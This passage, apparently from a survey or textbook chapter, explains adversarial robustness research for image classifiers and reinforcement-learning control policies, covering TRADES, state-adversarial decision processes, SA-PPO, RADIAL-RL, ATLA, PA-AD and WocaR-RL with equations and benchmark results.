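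Two changes to the training objective have lasted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies the image correctly but some change within the budget alters the answer. The rates of these failures add up:

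$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its worst neighbour, whether or not those predictions are correct. The attack therefore maximises disagreement with the network's own prediction and does not use the label. A larger β makes predictions more stable but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

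On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 87.14 percent and a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent, which means a natural error of 12.9 percent and a boundary error of 43.1 percent. The TRADES network, with the same architecture, has a clean accuracy of 84.92 percent and a robust accuracy of 53.08 percent. Its natural error is about 2 points higher, at 15.1 percent, and its boundary error is about 11 points lower, at 31.8 percent. The TRADES loss may not account for all of the improvement, because Rice and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 53.42 percent with plain PGD training and early stopping, though on a wider network.

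Adversarial weight perturbation, from Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), attacks the parameters as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here v is a small change to the parameters, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. At each update, the trainer:

1. attacks the images as before;
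2. shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those attacked images;
3. computes the training gradient at the shifted parameters;
4. undoes the shift and applies the update.

Training then favours parameters that still work well when changed slightly, which reduces robust overfitting. Adding the method to TRADES on the same architecture raised robust accuracy from 53.08 to 56.17 percent and clean accuracy slightly, to 85.36 percent.

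### Why robustness usually costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no method can avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95 percent of cases and −y in the rest. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

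With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on this average. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, the mean shifts to −0.03y and the classifier is right 0.1 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

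In this problem, any classifier with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so clean accuracy of 99 percent limits robust accuracy to 19 percent. This is because an attacked input from class +1 with a correct strong feature has exactly the same distribution as an unaltered input from class −1 with a wrong strong feature. A classifier with high clean accuracy must label nearly all inputs from this distribution −1, so it gets the attacked ones wrong.

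The theorem holds for any amount of training data, because the conflict is in the problem itself. Whether photographs have the same conflict is an empirical question. If they did, extra data and larger networks should not narrow the gap much, but on CIFAR-10 they have narrowed it considerably, as these RobustBench results at a budget of 8/255 show. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

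| Training | Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD (2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Adversarial (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |

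The models in the last three rows have the same architecture. More and better data raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by nearly 14, so a large part of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of data. The comparison is somewhat biased toward robust training, because an ordinary network might also improve with the same extra images.

Bunzel's comparison is less encouraging. Among networks with an ordinary counterpart of the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of these networks are old, and the ordinary figures come from papers with different training recipes. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a closer comparison because it trained three sizes of the same ImageNet network both ways. The ordinary versions reached 80.4, 81.7 and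 82.7 percent. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained ones at 72.3, 74.0 and 73.8 percent, so the largest network lost the most accuracy, 8.9 points.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, reduces the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness by combining the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it has a clean accuracy of 83.1 percent and a robust accuracy of 41.8 percent, compared with 75.2 and 42.7 percent for the most robust single network. The tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-10, where it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy but loses 4 points of robust accuracy relative to the leading model.

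Clean accuracy also doesn't reflect the loss of accuracy in fog that Ford and colleagues measured. Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 74.4 percent accurate in the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks were 22.0 to 38.8 percent accurate.

### The best results in 2026 and the limits of scale

A copy of RobustBench's tables from May 2026 has these leaders:

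| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Network | WideResNet-94-16 | Swin-L |
| Parameters, approximately | 365 million | 200 million |
| Clean accuracy | 93.68% | 78.62% |
| Robust accuracy | 73.71% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million synthetic images. Extra data is rarer on ImageNet, where Bunzel counts only one robust network out of 30 that used it. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaders date from 2024 or earlier, as does every other network on RobustBench. Both are less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet.

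The leaderboard contains only submitted networks, and at least one ImageNet result outside it is much higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported about 71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, using a network with roughly a billion parameters and a dataset of about a billion web images. Robustness on ImageNet was therefore still improving with scale at the largest size anyone had tried.

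Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where scaling leads on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula. For images of perfect quality it reduces to

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E remains. The fit also shows how to spend a budget. With good synthetic data, ten times the computing power is best spent on a network about 3.6 times larger and a dataset about 2.7 times larger. Following such guidance, the researchers matched the previous record with 20 percent less training computation, then beat it by 3 points with more.

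With further scaling, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited resources. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. These forecasts extrapolate very far beyond the data and assume the training methods of the time, so a better method could change them.

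Part of the remaining gap may come from test labels that no longer fit the attacked images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also score about 90 percent on a fully attacked test set. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label was no longer right, and a network marked wrong on those images would be agreeing with the people who looked at them. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack has to alter the visible shape of the object to fool a robust network.

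## Training control policies on attacks chosen one step at a time

A gradient attack on a classifier raises the loss against the correct label. A control policy has no such label, because it is trained on rewards rather than correct actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* treats the action the policy prefers as the correct one. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss against that action and uses it to change the observation so that the policy is less likely to choose the action.

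The gradient calculation needs an adjustment for a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates each action's Q-value, the total discounted reward expected after taking it. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change its choice, and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities before computing the gradient. An attacker without access to the network can train another policy on the same game and attack that one instead. The resulting changes to the picture still lowered the original policy's score in most games, though by less than changes computed with access to the network.

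The attacker can also choose when to act. In Pong, Kos and Song altered frames only when the policy's estimate of future reward was high, which usually meant the policy was about to score. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective, whereas altering every tenth frame changed about 125 and did little damage.

### Using the value network to find a worse action

Making the best action less likely does not necessarily lead to a bad one. Suppose a car can hold its lane (Q-value 10), drift slightly (9.8) or swerve into a barrier (−50). An attack that only discourages holding the lane may produce the drift, which costs almost nothing. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore aim for the action with the lowest Q-value:

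1. Find the worst action for the true state, according to the value network.
2. Compute the direction in which changing the observation makes that action more likely.
3. Try several random distances in that direction, within the budget.
4. For each altered observation, find the action the policy would take and look up its Q-value in the true state.
5. Use the observation that leads to the lowest Q-value.

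For continuous actions such as motor commands, the DDPG algorithm trains one network to choose the action (the actor) and another to estimate its value (the critic). The attacker follows the critic's gradient towards lower estimated values.

On the cart-pole and on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill, this attack reduced reward more than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) did. Even the random-sampling attack, which also uses the value network, beat FGSM. With so few inputs, identifying which action is bad apparently matters more than having the gradient.

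Pattanaik and colleagues then retrained ordinary policies under attack. At every step, the policy acted on an attacked observation, and the usual learning rule then updated the network. The attack budget was 0.03 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 0.05 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with states scaled between 0 and 1.

The retrained policies were tested under changed physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, not on attacked observations. Over a wide range of settings, their average reward was higher than that of ordinary policies trained for the same number of steps. On Mountain Car, the gains came mostly when the engine was barely strong enough for the task. This is evidence that the policies tolerate physical variation, but it doesn't show that they resist attacks.

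Zhang and colleagues later tested this kind of training against observation attacks, and it performed poorly. An ordinary DDPG policy for Hopper earned a reward of 3302 without an attack and 606 under the strongest attack. A policy trained with attacks at every step earned 973 without an attack and 24 under the strongest one. Constant attacks may have left the policy too little good experience to learn from.

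### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues wanted a theory for this setting before designing a defence. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a set of observations B(s) to the ordinary version. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the policy an observation ŝ from B(s) instead. The analysis assumes that the attacker chooses ŝ by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

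For a fixed policy π, the value of each state under the optimal adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

Here p gives the chance of each next state s′ and R is the reward. The term $\tilde V(s')$ accounts for later attacks. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In a small problem, this computes the worst case exactly.

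Finding the optimal adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary's actions are false observations and its reward is the policy's loss. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses this to plan attacks over whole episodes.

Finding the best policy is harder, and one may not exist. Zhang and colleagues prove this with three states and two actions:

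- In state 1, "stay" earns nothing, while "move" earns 1 and leads to state 2.
- In states 2 and 3, "stay" earns 1, while "move" earns nothing and leads to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1.

The attacker can report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the values under the worst attack are:

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
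| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is the best one without an attack and is worth 100 in every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because a false report always triggers the wrong action. A policy that chooses at random ignores the observation, so the attacker can't influence it, and no deterministic policy matches or beats it from every starting state. This differs from an ordinary decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

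No policy in this example is optimal, because an optimal policy would have to be at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay whatever state the attacker reports, including state 1. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, while the random policy earns 50.

Knowing how often each starting state occurs makes the result less discouraging. In this example, there is then a policy with the highest average value, although which policy that is depends on the frequencies. The proof also covers only policies that use only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a policy that remembers earlier observations could do better.

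### Bounding the loss from an attack

A further theorem gives a reason to keep actions stable. It limits how much value the optimal adversary can remove:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

V is the value without an attack. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to the same set of actions. If no allowed observation changes the policy's action probabilities, the attacker can't reduce the policy's value.

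The bound is too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy's value can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It still supports training policies so that attacks change their action probabilities less.

### Finding and penalising the largest change in action

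The defence for PPO, which Zhang and colleagues call SA-PPO, makes the bound's right-hand side smaller during training. The policy has a mean action μ(s) and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, which does not depend on the state. The penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

For a single motor, the expression inside the maximum is the squared change in its mean command divided by the variance of the noise. Doubling the change quadruples the penalty. Training works as follows:

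1. Run the policy on unaltered observations and record what happens.
2. For each recorded state, search within the budget for the observation that changes the action distribution most.
3. Add the penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual PPO loss.
4. Update the policy and repeat, raising the budget gradually to its full size.

Step 2 alone is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. The search cannot start with a plain gradient step because both the difference and its gradient are zero at the true observation. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each search step and find that ten steps are enough. Alternatively, they penalise an upper bound on the largest difference, which covers any worse observation that a search might miss.

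The penalty has the same role as the TRADES penalty for image classifiers. Unlike in Pattanaik and colleagues' retraining, the policy in SA-PPO acts on true observations while collecting experience. However, the theorem requires stability in every state, and the penalty covers only the states the policy visits.

For a DQN, the corresponding penalty protects the preferred action $a^*$:

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

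The penalty keeps falling until $a^*$ leads every other action by at least a small constant $c$ at every allowed observation. This version is called SA-DQN.

The table shows average rewards for PPO policies, first without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks. The budgets are ℓ∞ limits on changes to the normalised sensor readings.

| Robot and budget | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked in training | SA-PPO with noisy search |
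|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3523 / 1403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4912 / 2468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6624 / 6074 |

SA-PPO kept most of its reward on Humanoid but lost about half of it or more on the other two robots. The version with the upper bound did slightly worse under the strongest attack on all three robots. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and SA-PPO was generally more robust across the runs.

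The comparison is somewhat unfair to attack-based training. PPO learns the value of states rather than actions, so the training attack was designed to find observations that resemble bad states. But the action a policy would take in a bad state isn't necessarily harmful in the true one. On Walker2d, this attack lowered the ordinary policy's reward only slightly, from 4620 to 4589.

The MAD attack also missed most of the ordinary Walker2d policy's weakness. It left the policy with a reward of 4469, so a tester who used only MAD would have concluded that the policy was already robust. Only the robust Sarsa attack reduced the reward to 914. For this attack, the researchers run the frozen policy, train a new critic on the resulting experience, and penalise the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly. They then follow the critic's gradient towards a false observation that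 triggers a low-value action.

The same approach worked better on a simpler task. In an inverted pendulum task with an attack budget of 0.3, attacks cut an ordinary DDPG policy's reward from 1000 to 92, while a policy trained with the upper-bound penalty kept its full reward of 1000.

### RADIAL-RL and the overlap between actions

Requiring every action to stay the same is stricter than necessary, since switching between two equally good actions does no harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, which focuses on harmful changes of action. It passes the whole range of observations within the budget through the network layer by layer to compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's Q-value.

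If a is the action taken and y is another action, the penalty is

$$\sum_y D(y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12D(y)\big),\qquad D(y)=\max\big(0,Q(a)-Q(y)\big).$$

The bars above and below Q mark the upper and lower bounds. D(y) is the value lost by switching to y and also sets the safety margin between the two ranges.

Suppose action a has a Q-value of 10, a second action has 9.8, a third has 4, and an attack can move each value by up to 2. The ranges of the first two actions overlap heavily, but the penalty for that pair is only 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.78. The third action's range ends at 6, which is 2 below a's lower bound of 8. The required margin is 3, so the third action's penalty is 6 × 1 = 6.

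Oikarinen and colleagues point out that SA-DQN requires a fixed lead of 1 instead, even between actions of nearly equal value. This can distort the Q-values, and they found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated them in an episode of the Atari game Freeway.

RADIAL is also sensitive to the choice of margin. On another game, RoadRunner, the policy scored 20,385 without an attack when the margin was a quarter of D(y), 44,495 when it was half and 4,870 when it was three quarters.

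The overlap penalty needs a separate output for each action, so it doesn't work for continuous motor commands. The PPO version of RADIAL bounds the training loss instead. The bound uses the lowest probability the policy could give an action under attack if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. Minimising this bound makes good actions likely and bad actions unlikely under any perturbation within the attack budget.

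Oikarinen and colleagues trained both kinds of robust Atari policy to withstand changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The table gives average scores over 20 runs without an attack, then under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks of 1/255 and 5/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 / 0 | 45,870 / 44,300 / 3,350 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 23,820 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 30 / 0 | 1,238 / 1,237 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,350 / 1,183 |
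| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 27.7 | 33.2 / 33.4 / 29.1 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −20 | 21 / 21 / 21 |

Both defences work at the budget they trained for, but RADIAL holds up better at larger budgets. It also took about half as long to train, 17 hours compared with 35. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on RADIAL's overlap penalty.

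For simulated robots, the corresponding rewards were measured without an attack and under a MAD attack with a budget of 0.15. The attack budget during training was 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.075 for the other robots.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3635 / 670 | 3776 / 3652 | 5252 / 3895 |
| Hopper | 2741 / 970 | 3585 / 2248 | 3737 / 2499 |
| HalfCheetah | 5566 / 1484 | 4175 / 4173 | 4724 / 4009 |

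On HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy still earned a reward of 5179 under an attack of size 0.075, more than either robust policy. Robust training lowered reward on this task and helped only against larger attacks. These figures may also be too favourable to all three methods, given how much vulnerability the MAD attack failed to expose on Walker2d.

The tests of RADIAL-PPO also included games with randomly generated levels. In Fruitbot, the ordinary policy and RADIAL both scored 26.1 on the full range of levels without an attack. An attack of 5/255 reduced the ordinary policy's score to 8.5 and RADIAL's to 25.8. In Jumper, RADIAL lowered the score on the training levels from 8.7 to 6.6 when there was no attack.

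All these tests limit how much each input can change. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary policies can be more robust than SA-DQN-style and RADIAL policies to changes such as altered brightness and rotation.

### Delayed damage and safety violations

An attack that changes the current action may not lower the episode's final score. On Freeway, some PGD attacks slightly raised the scores of robust policies, probably because the original actions were not the best ones. But a single change early on can completely alter the rest of the episode. The share of actions that stay the same therefore does not reliably predict the final score.

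Oikarinen and colleagues propose a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, they use bounds on the network's outputs to list every action an attack might trigger, then make the policy take the one it rates lowest. On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN's score fell from 44,300 under PGD to zero in this test, while RADIAL scored 45,770. The zero may be too pessimistic, because loose bounds can include actions that no allowed observation would trigger. Even so, SA-DQN's high score under PGD was not enough to establish that it was robust.

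The greedy test chooses attacks one step at a time. An attacker who always seeks the largest immediate change might steer a car left and then right, so that the errors cancel, while slightly smaller errors that all point left would take it out of its lane. Attacks based on a value network account for future reward, but their estimate assumes that the policy will see true observations from the next step onwards. It can therefore understate the harm of a small error now that makes a later attack more damaging.

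Looking a few steps ahead did not help the attacker much in one small trial. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model of each robot's movements and used it to find observations that would push the robot furthest off course after three steps. RADIAL-PPO earned a reward of 4350 on Walker2d under this attack, compared with 4475 under MAD. But the attack tried to push the robot off course rather than make it fail, and it planned only three steps ahead, which is very short.

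The training penalties and tests also leave out safety cost. SA-PPO penalises a change in action by its size, regardless of whether it moves a robot towards a person or away from one. RADIAL-DQN weighs changes by lost reward, so it gives almost no weight to a switch between two actions that earn the same reward, even if only one of them breaks a speed limit. The theorem behind SA-PPO would still hold with cost in place of reward, but the bound would be just as loose. Finding out whether steadier actions reduce violations requires tests on tasks that count violations separately from reward, like those Liu and colleagues used.

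## Training against the strongest attack over a whole episode

An attack chosen one step at a time can miss the worst outcome. For example, suppose a policy passes up to two junctions, and an attacker can falsify the policy's observations at both.

- At the first junction, action A ends the episode with a reward of 10 and action C ends it with 0. Action B pays 4 and leads to the second junction.
- At the second junction, the right action pays 5 and the wrong one pays −100.

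Without an attack, the policy chooses A and earns 10. An attacker who uses the undisturbed policy's Q-values finds 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C, and so forces C, for a total of 0. Those values are calculated on the assumption that the policy will choose correctly at the second junction. An attacker who plans ahead forces B and then the wrong action at the second junction, for a total of −96.

The planning attacker works backwards. If a false observation can trigger the wrong action at the second junction, arriving there is worth −100 and B is worth 4 − 100 = −96. If the policy is too stable to be fooled there, B is worth 9 and forcing C is the best attack after all. So an action's harm depends on how vulnerable the policy will be later. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common one-step attacks into four types and proves that all four can miss the strongest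 attack.

### The attacker's own decision problem

Finding the optimal adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem because the attacker can treat the policy as part of the environment. If the attacker reports ŝ when the true state is s, the chance of each next state s′ is

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

A large penalty keeps the adversary from choosing observations beyond the perturbation budget. For a fixed policy, finding the strongest attack is itself a Markov decision process, which has an optimal solution under mild conditions. An optimal adversary therefore exists for any fixed policy, even where the state-adversarial decision process has no optimal policy. No other attack within the budget can reduce the policy's expected reward further from any starting state.

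That guarantee covers one policy and one budget, and retraining the policy changes the problem the attacker has to solve. It also assumes that the policy reacts only to its current observation. If the policy has a memory, the attacker's state has to include the contents of that memory.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* demonstrates the exact version on a small grid with a target and several traps. The attacker may report the agent's position as one of the neighbouring cells. The agent's policy is a lookup table that always reaches the target when there is no attack, but the optimal adversary repeatedly drives the agent into a trap. Because the policy doesn't use a neural network, the weakness lies in the route it takes, and smoothing a network's outputs would not remove it.

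The attacker's problem can't be solved exactly for a simulated robot, so a second network is trained as the adversary using PPO, the same algorithm that trained the policy. The adversary receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the training code clips to the budget. Training the adversary requires running the policy many times, but it doesn't require access to the policy's gradients.

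The learned adversary did more damage than robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, robust Sarsa cut an ordinary policy's reward from 5687 to 268, and the learned adversary cut it to −872. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding figures were 7117, 489 and −660. The negative rewards mean the robot ran backwards, whereas robust Sarsa mostly made it stop. The learned adversary's advantage was smaller on Hopper and Walker2d.

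### Alternating training with learned adversaries

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the policy and the adversary in turns:

1. Freeze the adversary. Let the policy practise on the falsified observations, and update it to earn more reward.
2. Freeze the policy. Let the adversary practise against it, and update the adversary to reduce the policy's reward.
3. Repeat until training ends.

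The attacks therefore become stronger as the policy improves. Pattanaik and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their policy without training the attacker to find the most harmful sequences of attacks.

With the adversary frozen, the policy operates in a partially observable Markov decision process, which is harder to solve than a fully observable one because the same reading can come from several true states. The best policy usually depends on past observations and actions.

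Memory helps because it lets a policy combine readings from different steps. Suppose a robot in a corridor gets position readings that are off by at most one cell. It reads cell 3, takes one step to the right and then reads cell 6. The first reading means it started in cell 2, 3 or 4, so it is now in cell 3, 4 or 5. The second reading means it is now in cell 5, 6 or 7, so it must be in cell 5. A policy without memory would have only the second reading and could not tell which of those three cells the robot was in.

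Zhang and colleagues had left open whether memory could help. In the small grid with traps, a policy with eight memory states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. Exact methods do not scale to robots, so ATLA uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step.

The table gives average rewards without an attack and then under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, including the learned adversary. Each entry is for the policy with median robustness among 21 trained. SA-PPO is the earlier defence that penalises changes in action, and the last column adds a similar penalty to ATLA.

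| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3705 / 1076 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 | 3291 / 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 1086 | 4487 / 2908 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 | 3842 / 3239 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4292 / 2511 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 | 5359 / 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 3632 / 3028 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 | 6157 / 4806 |

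Without memory, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on all four robots. The researchers claim that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures contradict this. Memory alone was no defence either. An ordinary LSTM policy, trained without an adversary, fell to a reward of −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

The combination in the last column was the most robust on every robot, which fits the idea that a policy can fail for two reasons. Its network may react too sharply to a small change, which the penalty addresses, or its plan may pass too close to states where it would fail, which training with the adversary addresses. On Hopper, strengthening the penalty alone did not make SA-PPO as robust as the combination, and at the largest setting its reward without an attack fell to 1436.

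### Planning attacks in action space

The learned adversary has to choose a change to every number in the observation. Hopper has 11 numbers, but a video game frame has thousands, which makes the adversary's learning problem very hard. The game may offer at most 18 actions, so Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, splits the work between a learned "director", which chooses what to make the policy do, and an "actor", which computes the false observation that makes the policy do it.

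1. The director looks at the true state and picks a target action â.
2. The actor searches within the budget for the observation that most favours â:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big].$$

3. The policy acts on that observation, and the environment moves on.
4. The director receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

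Step 2 is a standard gradient attack and needs no learning. At the two junctions, the director would only have to learn "B, then the wrong action", and the actor could work out the pixel changes. This version applies to policies that always take their preferred action. When a policy chooses at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, paired with an exact actor, produces an optimal attack.

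The difference was very large on Atari games. One Pong policy scored 21 without an attack. By changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, PA-AD cut the score to −21, the lowest possible. The earlier learned adversary, trained for the same number of steps, left the score at 20. A simple gradient attack with no planning cut it to −10.

PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in policies that had looked robust. PA-ATLA replaces the adversary in the alternating training loop with PA-AD. The table gives the lowest reward under the older attacks alone, and then with PA-AD included.

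| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA, memory and penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1076 / 856 | 1772 / 1232 | 1529 / 1529 |
| Walker2d | 2908 / 1042 | 3239 / 1224 | 3450 / 2248 |
| Ant | 2511 / −1296 | 3765 / 220 | 3694 / 2986 |
| HalfCheetah | 3028 / 2512 | 4806 / 2576 | 4872 / 3840 |

On Ant, the ATLA policy kept about 70 percent of its reward under every attack known when its designers tested it, but it kept 4 percent under PA-AD, a later attack with the same budget.

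### What is lost when the adversary is a trained network

The proofs for both learned attacks concern the exact solution of the attacker's problem. A trained network may stop well short of it, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* accordingly puts "optimal" in quotation marks. For any policy,

$$\text{reward under the optimal adversary}\;\le\;\text{reward under a trained adversary}.$$

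A low reward under a trained adversary therefore shows that the policy is fragile, but a fragile policy can still earn a high reward if the adversary has learned badly.

The earlier learned adversary and PA-AD both have optimal formulations, but in several experiments another attack was stronger. On Pong, an attack with no planning did more damage than the earlier adversary. On an ordinary HalfCheetah policy, PA-AD reduced the reward to −356, while the earlier adversary reduced it to −660. On Hopper, even the policy trained against PA-AD earned less against the earlier adversary (1529) than against PA-AD (2521).

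The shortfall also affects training. If the adversary misses a weakness, the policy isn't trained to avoid it. And if the adversary keeps using one kind of attack, the policy may learn a defense that works only against that kind. A PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, learned to hop on one leg. It earned a high reward under attack, but the designers of a rival method suspect that it had overfitted to its training adversary.

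### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

That rival method is WocaR-RL, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Training an adversary roughly doubles the practice and computation required, so WocaR-RL skips the adversary and estimates the worst-case value directly. It repeatedly applies the update

$$\underline Q(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big],$$

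where $A_{adv}(s')$ is the set of actions that some allowed false observation would trigger in state s′. An ordinary Q-value update has the best next action in that place. The update converges to the policy's exact value under the optimal adversary. At the two junctions, it gives 10 for A, −96 for B and 0 for C.

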